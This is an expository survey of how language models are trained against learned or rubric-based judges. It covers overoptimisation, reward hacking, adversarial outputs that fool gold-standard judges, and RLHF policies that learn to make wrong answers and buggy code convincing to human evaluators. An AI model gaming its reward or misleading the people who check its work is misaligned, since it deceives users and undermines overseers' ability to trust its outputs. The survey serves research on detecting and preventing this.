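The same rise and fall appeared in an early study of learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a policy can train on an imperfect judge before its true quality drops. Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers.

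They then optimised answers against the smaller judges using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the judge selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. With both methods, the gold-standard score rose at first and later fell, while the small judge's score kept rising.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. In the worked example it is about 3.0 at the peak and 6.7 by round 80. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold-standard score R:

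Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly optimisation begins to do harm, and both depend on the judge. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses the gain at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. They are more cautious about the reinforcement learning formula, which can't hold near the start because its slope there is infinite.

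Larger judges had a smaller β, so policies could train on them for longer. Training judges on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, judges of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

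Penalizing the model for drifting from the starting model didn't improve the results either. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Their explanation for the fall matches the distinction between random and exploitable errors. Suppose the judge's score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. If the two also have the same variance, only half of any increase in the score is real. True quality improves less than the score does, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

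Gao and colleagues also predicted, but didn't test, how much retraining the judge during optimisation would help. If developers retrain it k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the final gold-standard score rises by β × d × ln k. Retraining reduces only the harm that β describes, so the loss from ordinary noise remains.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If the judge learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by a divergence of at most K, the possible gain in true quality grows roughly as:

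√(min{ln M, K})

In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt, the policy in effect chooses the best of at most about 2pM draws. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N). By a separate argument, the gain from moving a distance K is at most σ√(2K), and the smaller of the two limits applies.

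So a developer should let K grow roughly as ln(pM). A smaller K leaves some possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from extra data. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each judge, they found the highest gold-standard score that any amount of optimisation achieved. With the smallest judge and error-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. These results rule out √M and M but barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the larger judges, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. When noise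 reversed about a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest judge.

The experiment selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written. It didn't train a policy, which might learn to produce answers the original model would almost never give, so the rule is more useful for deciding how many comparisons to collect than for predicting when a policy in training will find a weakness in its judge.

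### When the gold standard can be fooled

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger models. Experiments by Liu and colleagues in March 2026 show why that warning matters. They trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 scores from a gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, then used the Qwen3 judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B). The gold-standard judge scored each policy on 1,000 new prompts at different stages of training.

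The judges that scored without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and every policy trained on them ended in severe reward hacking. As in 2022, performance peaked higher and fell later with a larger judge, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall.

The reasoning judges, which had 4 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Policies trained on these judges improved slowly on the gold-standard score until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The high-scoring policies had learned to produce adversarial outputs that received undeserved high scores from both the reasoning judges and the gold-standard judge.

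These outputs also scored well with a judge that played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 39.1% on hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The other two policies trained with reasoning judges scored lower, and Liu and colleagues think this is due to differences between the starting models.

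The table adds two 8-billion-parameter judges to the earlier comparison between static accuracy, measured as agreement with the gold standard, and results in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Stayed low or fell |
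| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth judges, whose agreement differs by only 0.05. The gold-standard judge preferred the policies trained with the judge that had slightly lower agreement and half as many parameters. The main difference was that this smaller judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges, those that imitated shorter reasoning had lower agreement and led to weaker policies.

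Imitating the reasoning may have given the small judges a better understanding of quality, or it may have passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses. If it passed on weaknesses, a policy trained to score well with a small judge would find outputs that also scored well with the large one. The adversarial outputs favour this second explanation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it directly.

The rubrics that failed to fix the 14-billion-parameter judge came from the gold-standard judge. They raised the smaller judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 before any training, but added only about two points after training. The smaller judge read the criteria but gave one overall score, so this result doesn't show what would happen if a judge scored each criterion separately.

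### When people are the judges

Human judges' errors can also pass into a policy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

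For the question task, they tried two learned rewards, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one based on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which answers came from the trained policy.

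| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. The trained policies were better at inventing or selecting evidence, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote and were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward, those policies became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

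The study became well known as evidence that ordinary training can produce this behaviour by accident. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem with that interpretation. Wen and colleagues' code had cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but had almost no way to check whether it was right. In the earlier formula, t − f for correctness was probably close to zero, so training mainly rewarded persuasiveness.

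Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing passage alone can't explain the original reward hacking.

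Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, since people with little time can't check a long passage either. That is a reasonable model of some human supervision, but their paper didn't describe the restriction. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policies, for which the code had truncated about a third of the problems. The original results still show what can happen when a judge can't see the evidence it needs, but they are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens when the judge can see that evidence.

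### Accurate judges that teach slowly

A judge can also train a model poorly without rewarding any wrong answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a judge's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread with reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the current policy is likely to write.

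Suppose the correct ranking of four replies, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. One judge scores them 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, which ranks them all correctly with a reward variance of only 0.000125. Another judge scores them 6, 8, 4 and 2. It gets one of the six pairs wrong by placing B above A, but its reward variance is 5, which is 40,000 times as large.

Razin and colleagues proved a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The limit rises as the variance falls, in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the two judges behaved this way on every prompt, the limit would be about 34 times as long for the perfectly accurate one. The researchers also proved that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable value for every possible answer, training with a perfectly accurate judge can be slower by any factor than training with one that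 ranks almost every pair wrongly.

GRPO would remove the difference in this small example, because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. But if each score also contained random noise of 0.1, the noise would obscure the differences between the first judge's scores, and dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the noise as well. A judge that rounded to whole numbers would give all four replies a 5, so the policy would learn nothing from them.

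In their proofs, Razin and colleagues assume exact calculations that are impossible for a real language model, but they report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some cases, a policy improved more with an imperfect judge than with the true reward, because the judge's scores for the policy's answers were more spread out.

The variance of a judge's scores depends on the policy as well as the judge. A judge that clearly separates a weak model's answers may give nearly equal scores to all of a stronger model's answers, so the best judge for one policy can be a poor choice for another. Widely spaced scores speed up learning, including learning from the judge's mistakes.

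## The case for learning one overall reward

The argument for a single reward model is that one score, learned from enough comparisons, can capture aspects of quality that people recognise but can't write down. Many developers still train on single reward models, although policies have repeatedly learned to exploit them. Even *Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes a rubric-based alternative, describes these models as the standard source of reward in training from human feedback.

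### Quality that nobody has written down

A doctor who reads two replies to the patient with chest tightness may prefer one immediately but struggle to say why. Perhaps the better reply sounds calm without dismissing the symptom. A doctor writing a rubric in advance might not think of that, and a judge that checks only the listed criteria would then ignore it. A judge trained on many such choices can learn any feature that affected them, including ones the doctors never noticed.

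Forum votes offer some evidence for this, because a vote doesn't include the voter's reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers to the same question on the forum StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on votes from the whole site and another on votes from its mathematics board alone. The two judges predicted the preferences of chatbot users almost equally well, at 62.8% and 62.9%, and their scores differed by at most 2.5 points on each of four other benchmarks.

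A rubric for maths answers would probably not transfer to general chat so easily. But much of the transfer may come from the base model, which had already been trained on a huge amount of text on other subjects. The votes may mainly have trained it to use what it had learned from that text.

### Trade-offs that depend on the question

Suppose a rubric marks replies out of 10 for thoroughness and for brevity. A long reply gets 9 for thoroughness and 3 for brevity, and a short one gets 5 and 8. If thoroughness has a weight of w and brevity has a weight of 1 − w, the long reply scores higher when w is above 5/9. A patient with a new symptom may need the long reply, while a nurse checking a single dose may need the short one. If the marks are the same in both cases, no fixed weight picks the right reply for both.

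A single reward model reads the question and the answer together, so it can learn that thoroughness matters more for some questions than for others. A developer can also write new weights for separate criteria for every question, but then a person or model has to get them right each time.

### Comparisons by the million

People compare answers quickly, and websites collect their choices during ordinary use. Developers can therefore train judges on far more comparisons than experts could explain. Wang, Lin and colleagues used 15 million pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million pairs and trained on the best 26 million.

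*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding test of such judges. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, maths, safety, relevance and questions with several right answers. In most of these categories, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The table compares judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training-set sizes for the first two come from *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

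| Single reward model | Comparisons used in training | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | More than 2.4 million | 53.4 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B, version 0.2 | 80,000 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 26 million | 84.1 |
| The same, experimental version | 26 million, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 86.5 |

The second judge beat the first with about a thirtieth of the data. They started from different base models, so data quality may not explain the whole gap, but the number of comparisons alone isn't enough to predict how good a judge will be.

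In Malik and colleagues' results, the standard Skywork judge outscored much larger models that reason or apply written criteria. LMUnit, a rubric-based judge with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. These results date from mid-2025, before the current generation of frontier models. The Skywork judge also did best on exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", but scored only 66.3. A short program can check that instruction perfectly, so learning from millions of comparisons is a poor way to enforce it.

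### How the Skywork data were made

Liu, Zeng and colleagues built their training set in two stages. In the first, people labelled a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and the system tested the current judge on them. For each comparison the judge got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from a large unverified pool. If the judge was right with 90% confidence, the system retrieved only one similar comparison. A group of language models then labelled the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the judge trained on the results. Eight rounds produced about 1 million comparisons.

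The second stage needed no new human labels. If the first-stage judge agreed with a pair's existing label, the system kept that label. Otherwise, the language models relabelled the pair. Another judge, trained only on human-verified comparisons, helped select other pairs.

This filtering mattered more than the size of the pool. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the starting judge. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of that version, produced a judge that beat the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters.

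Liu, Zeng and colleagues also varied the help that human labellers received. The starting judge averaged 71.0 across their benchmarks.

| What the labellers had | Judge's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task, desired qualities and a written guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, other models and a checking protocol | 74.2 |

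This weakens the argument from unspoken knowledge, because unaided choices improved the judge only slightly, while written criteria and fact-checking helped much more. A single reward model can still learn from the results without anyone turning them into a scoring rule, but some of its success comes from criteria that a person or model wrote down.

### Does more data keep helping?

Wang, Lin and colleagues trained judges with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on their 15 million pairs and tracked the loss on three kinds of test. With more data, judges of every size got steadily better at spotting answers that looked good but contained planted errors or missed the point. Mainly the larger judges improved on questions with known answers. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend.

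The researchers attribute this to the judges becoming less sensitive to style as they grew, while some of the subjective tests reward longer or richer answers. If so, the results partly reflect flaws in the tests. But fuzzy tasks are the main reason to learn a reward, and these results don't show that more votes help with them. The votes were more useful as preparation. Judges first trained on them did better after further training on 7,000 to 800,000 human comparisons. The gains exceeded 5% on many subtasks and were largest when human data were scarce.

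Aouad and colleagues' theory also predicts diminishing returns, and its upper limit applies no matter how the judge learns from its comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to 26 million would raise the limit by about 16% if every answer were relevant to every prompt, or about 30% if one in a thousand were. These figures are only a rough guide, because the StackExchange judges generalised further than the theory allows.

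Choosing comparisons well may therefore help more than collecting more of them. Driss, Frick and colleagues proposed a way to learn how much each comparison should count in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026). Every comparison starts with a weight of 1. They train a judge, measure its loss on a small set of trusted comparisons, calculate how changing each weight would have changed that loss, and adjust the weights accordingly.

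They applied this to 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with 6,796 science, maths and coding comparisons as the trusted set. On separate test comparisons, weighting cut the judge's loss by 15%, to 0.578, which puts the unweighted loss at about 0.68. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so most of the improvement over that baseline came from weighting. The judge had only 0.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might have benefited less. Weighting also let a mixture of human and Gemini 3 Flash labels outperform either source alone.

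The method lets a developer define quality by example, without written criteria, but the developer still has to choose the examples, even when the comparisons are made without human labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) created pairs by altering image captions from the web, and the choice of pairs determined which reward the judge learned. A judge learned more from these pairs than from the same number of curated ones.

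A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a policy well either. Malik and colleagues found that a policy can do significantly worse if its judge comes from a different model lineage, so the highest-scoring judge may be the wrong choice. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that single reward models tend to overfit and generalise poorly to unfamiliar data. It proposes keeping the single score but having a model reason first, which seems to make the judge rely less on superficial features.

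### One number for people who disagree

Some critics object to using a single score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in a well-known Anthropic dataset. Some of that disagreement is systematic because people want different things, and a single score doesn't capture it.

Suppose six people in ten slightly prefer reply A because it is friendlier, but A's advice would be dangerous for the other four. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the six and 5 points less to each of the four, B is better on average by 1.4 points. A comparison records which reply each person chose but not how much the choice mattered. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore puts A ahead by 0.41, the score difference for a 60% chance of being chosen.

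Wang, He and colleagues keep the learned judge but have it produce a range of scores. A language model reads the question and answer, and a small second network turns random noise into a possible score. Repeating this many times gives a distribution, which can have two peaks if people split into two groups. In tests against repeated human ratings, the distributions had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. A developer can use the average, or a cautious low estimate that penalises answers some people would strongly dislike.

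Policies trained with this judge also improved, but training still requires one reward for each answer, so the developer has to decide how to summarise the distribution. Rubrics have the same problem, since somebody has to combine the verdicts on separate criteria. The approaches differ mainly in whether people can see and change how the judge makes the trade-off.

### Looking inside a reward model with ARGO

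People usually can't tell why a single reward model gave an answer a score of, say, 7.2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the score reflects whatever criteria the raters happened to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. A judge trained on those labels can learn the same habit without anyone noticing.

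Defenders of the single score can reply that developers can inspect it after training. In the most direct attempt, *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI developed Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), which searches for a rubric that makes a separate judge reproduce a reward model's preferences. The judge is a fixed reasoning model, so only the rubric changes.

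For a question x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the reward model gives a probability that y₁ is better, and so does the judge when it follows the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average KL divergence between the two:

average of KL( P_reward model(y₁ beats y₂ | x), P_judge(y₁ beats y₂ | x, rubric) )

If the reward model gives y₁ a 73% chance and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is 0.037. If the judge gives it 40%, the divergence is 0.224, about six times as large. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities match. The objective therefore depends on both which answer the reward model prefers and how strongly it prefers it.

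The search repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes candidate rubrics, each with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to pairs of answers, and the rubric's score depends on how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
4. Feedback on which attempts worked goes into a rewritten prompt for the next round.

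Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies.

| | Rubric for population A | Rubric for population B |
|---|---|---|
| First criterion | Addresses the request directly | Gives exactly what the user asked for, with few extras |
| Place of accuracy | Fourth of eight criteria | Second of six |
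| Uncertain requests | Penalises refusing to guess when the user invites speculation | Prefers a focused question to a half-answer |
| Tone | Confident, and accepts the user's premise | Natural, without excessive validation |

The groups saw different prompts and answers as well as having different preferences, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

Some results favour a single reward model. For population A, rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, against about 64% for those fitted to the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model had smoothed out noise in those choices. This is plausible because a model trained on thousands of similar comparisons can learn the general preference even if many individual labels are careless.

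However, they don't say which labels they used to measure these two figures. Elsewhere in the study, accuracy means agreement with the reward model, which would give rubrics fitted to its labels an obvious advantage. If each kind of rubric was instead tested on its own kind of label, noise in the users' choices would lower the second figure however good the rubric was. Testing both kinds against the consensus of several new raters would be much more informative.

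The rubrics for population B also changed in a way that supports the argument about trade-offs. Early ones had strict overrides, such as capping the overall score at 3 if an answer invented a citation. Later ones used weights, including 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy, with adjustments for creative or sensitive requests. The final ones mostly dropped both and left the judge to weigh the criteria itself, and agreement with the reward model rose. But the rubrics changed in other ways too, and the reward model also gives a single overall score, so a judge that weighs everything together may simply be better at imitating it.

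ARGO also found the kind of flaw that critics expect. One rubric for population A rewarded concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, "even if minor inaccuracies". A policy trained on that reward model could learn to produce exactly what users ask for while getting more of the details wrong. Similarly, a reward model for web pages preferred a page with a stronger visual layout despite its broken buttons.

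Averaging can't remove systematic flaws like these. If most raters like confident answers and don't check them, the judge learns that preference more reliably from a larger sample.

Inspection lets developers find such a preference before training a policy on it, but it is incomplete. If the 76% does measure agreement with the reward model, the rubric failed to reproduce about a quarter of the model's choices. ARGO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so it could miss weaknesses that would appear when a policy is trained, as a test of static accuracy could. And it produces one rubric for a whole domain, which may be too coarse when the domain includes both sales reports and legal documents.

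Another option is to ask people for their reasons at the start. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected rubrics alongside a crowd's preferences on contested prompts. Scores based on those rubrics predicted human rankings that hadn't been used to build them. Developers can examine the stated reasons before they train a judge, though this approach brings back the problem of reasons that people can't put into words.

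A flaw in the learned rubric is also easier to find than to fix. A developer could delete the rubric's tolerance for minor inaccuracies and train a policy with a judge that follows the edited version, but Sodhi and colleagues haven't tested whether this would make the policy more accurate or just introduce new failures.

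## The case for splitting quality into checkable criteria

ARGO recovers a rubric from a trained reward model. Other researchers write the rubric first, have a judge check each criterion, and compute the reward from the verdicts. Their rubric may miss things that people value but can't put into words. However, anyone can read and change the criteria used to train the policy.

### From shared rules to a list for each prompt

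For its chatbot Sparrow (2022), DeepMind broke good conversation down into written rules, such as a ban on threats. It asked people whether a reply broke one particular rule, and trained a judge to answer the same question. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI similarly had people mark each step of a model's math solutions as right or wrong, and trained a judge to score the steps. This judge picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained only on final answers.

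A judge like this can rate a whole solution by multiplying its step scores, which is how Shan and Shao classify the method. A single bad step is then enough to give the solution a low score. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the solution scores about 60%, but if one of those steps has only a 10% chance, the score drops to about 6%.

In 2024, OpenAI used written rules in safety training. A language model checked whether short statements about each reply were true, such as that a refusal was judgemental, and the results became part of the reward. Each of the three projects used one set of standards for all prompts. Since 2025, many developers have had a model write a new list of criteria for each prompt, because an answer about chest pain and a cover letter need to be judged on different things.

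### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion i has a weight wᵢ, and the judge gives it a verdict sᵢ, usually 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted average:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a prompt with seven.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its training data in which the task is to decide how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man in the first four hours of treatment. He weighs 65 kg and has dangerously acidic blood, with a base deficit of 40. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The recommended initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous.

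The table uses five of the seven criteria in the rubric, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues gave each category in training. Reply A recommends the safe dose and explains why, but leaves out the calculation. Reply B calculates correctly but recommends the full 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
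| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Warns about correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Says that the deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The weights add up to 3.9. Reply A scores 2.6 / 3.9 = 0.67 and reply B scores 1.3 / 3.9 = 0.33, so training would favour A. But a reply that gave only the correct dose would score 1 / 3.9 = 0.26, less than reply B, whose advice could harm the patient. A weighted sum can therefore rank answers badly even when every verdict is right.

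### Why narrower questions might help

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge with a general prompt has to decide which qualities matter for a request as well as assess them. Evaluating an answer is supposed to be easier than producing one, and having to choose the criteria reduces that advantage. With a checklist, the judge only has to answer a series of specific yes-or-no questions.

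One of their examples is a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. A 72-billion-parameter judge with a general prompt gave 100 out of 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments from several languages. The same judge gave them 95 and 0 when it used a checklist with two items: whether the text was in Spanish, and whether the translation was accurate and complete. A single reward model also distinguished the two, so the example shows an advantage over a general prompt but not over a learned reward.

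Separate verdicts are also easier to audit. If a policy starts earning high rewards for bad answers, the developer can find which criterion the judge is passing too easily and rewrite it. With a single reward model, the developer would first have to reconstruct the criteria, as ARGO tries to do. Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues work, describes this as a change in people's role from labelling preferences to designing the standards.

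Separate criteria also let a judge give partial credit. If the policy writes 16 answers to the bicarbonate question and none recommends the right dose, a reward based only on the dose would score every answer 0, and the policy would learn nothing. With a rubric, an answer that warns about rapid correction still scores higher than one that doesn't. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues make this argument in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. They also have the judge check answers against reference material that the policy never sees.

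Finally, the developer can leave exact criteria, such as a word limit, to a short program instead of a judge.

### Training on rubrics in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues tested these ideas on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy wrote 16 answers per question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

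They used the rubrics in two ways. In one, the judge assessed each criterion separately and the formula above combined the verdicts. In the other, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. For comparison, they also trained policies on a plain score from 1 to 10, on a score the judge gave after reading a reference answer, and on four generic criteria used for every question.

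Whole-list scoring worked best. In the latest version of the study, which Gunjal and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026, whole-list scoring beat the plain score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For the first version, from July 2025, Scale AI reported a 28% gain on a subset of HealthBench, where the score rose from 24.9% to 31.9%. The generic criteria did worse because they missed what each question required.

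The best result for rubrics therefore comes from holistic judgement, in which the judge sees the criteria but doesn't score them separately. Scale AI concludes that a capable judge weighs criteria better than a simple formula does. However, separate scoring used both separate verdicts and weights that the researchers chose by hand, so the comparison can't show which of these made it perform worse.

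The HealthBench result may also overstate the method's benefit, because HealthBench is itself a rubric test and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge could have scored well in both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, since those questions have known answers.

Gunjal and colleagues also measured the value of expert guidance. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

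| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric by doctors | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points and a rubric alone added 8.1, while a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of the gain over the plain score therefore comes from giving the judge expert information, and a rubric is one way to do that. In the table, the weakest rubric method beat the reference answer by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues write that it clearly did better. What appears to be the same setup as in the fourth row scored 37.2% in another experiment, so gaps of about a point, including the doctors' slight disadvantage, probably mean little.

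The weights mattered less than one might expect from the formula. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls rarely catch anything because the model writing them struggles to predict a policy's mistakes.

Rubrics helped the weakest judge most. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, training with rubrics instead of the plain score raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, it rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%. This partly supports the claim that narrower questions are easier, though the benefit didn't shrink steadily as judges grew, since the gain was 0.8 points with the 32-billion-parameter judge and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

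### Checklists against a reward model

Viswanathan and colleagues compared checklists with single reward models. For each of 130,000 requests from real users, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a checklist and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100. The 7-billion-parameter policy wrote two answers to each request. The larger model scored each answer on every item 25 times, and the answer with the higher average, weighted by importance, counted as the better one.

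They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with direct preference optimisation, which makes the policy more likely to write the better answer of each pair. The table shows the policy's scores after training on different judges' choices. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer meets all the requirements in a request, and the other two benchmarks compare answers to more general requests.

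| Judge that chose the better answer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| 72B model without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B model with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The last two rows provide the cleanest comparison because the judge and scoring procedure were nearly the same in both. Training without the checklist made the policy slightly worse on all four benchmarks, while training with it improved the policy on all four.

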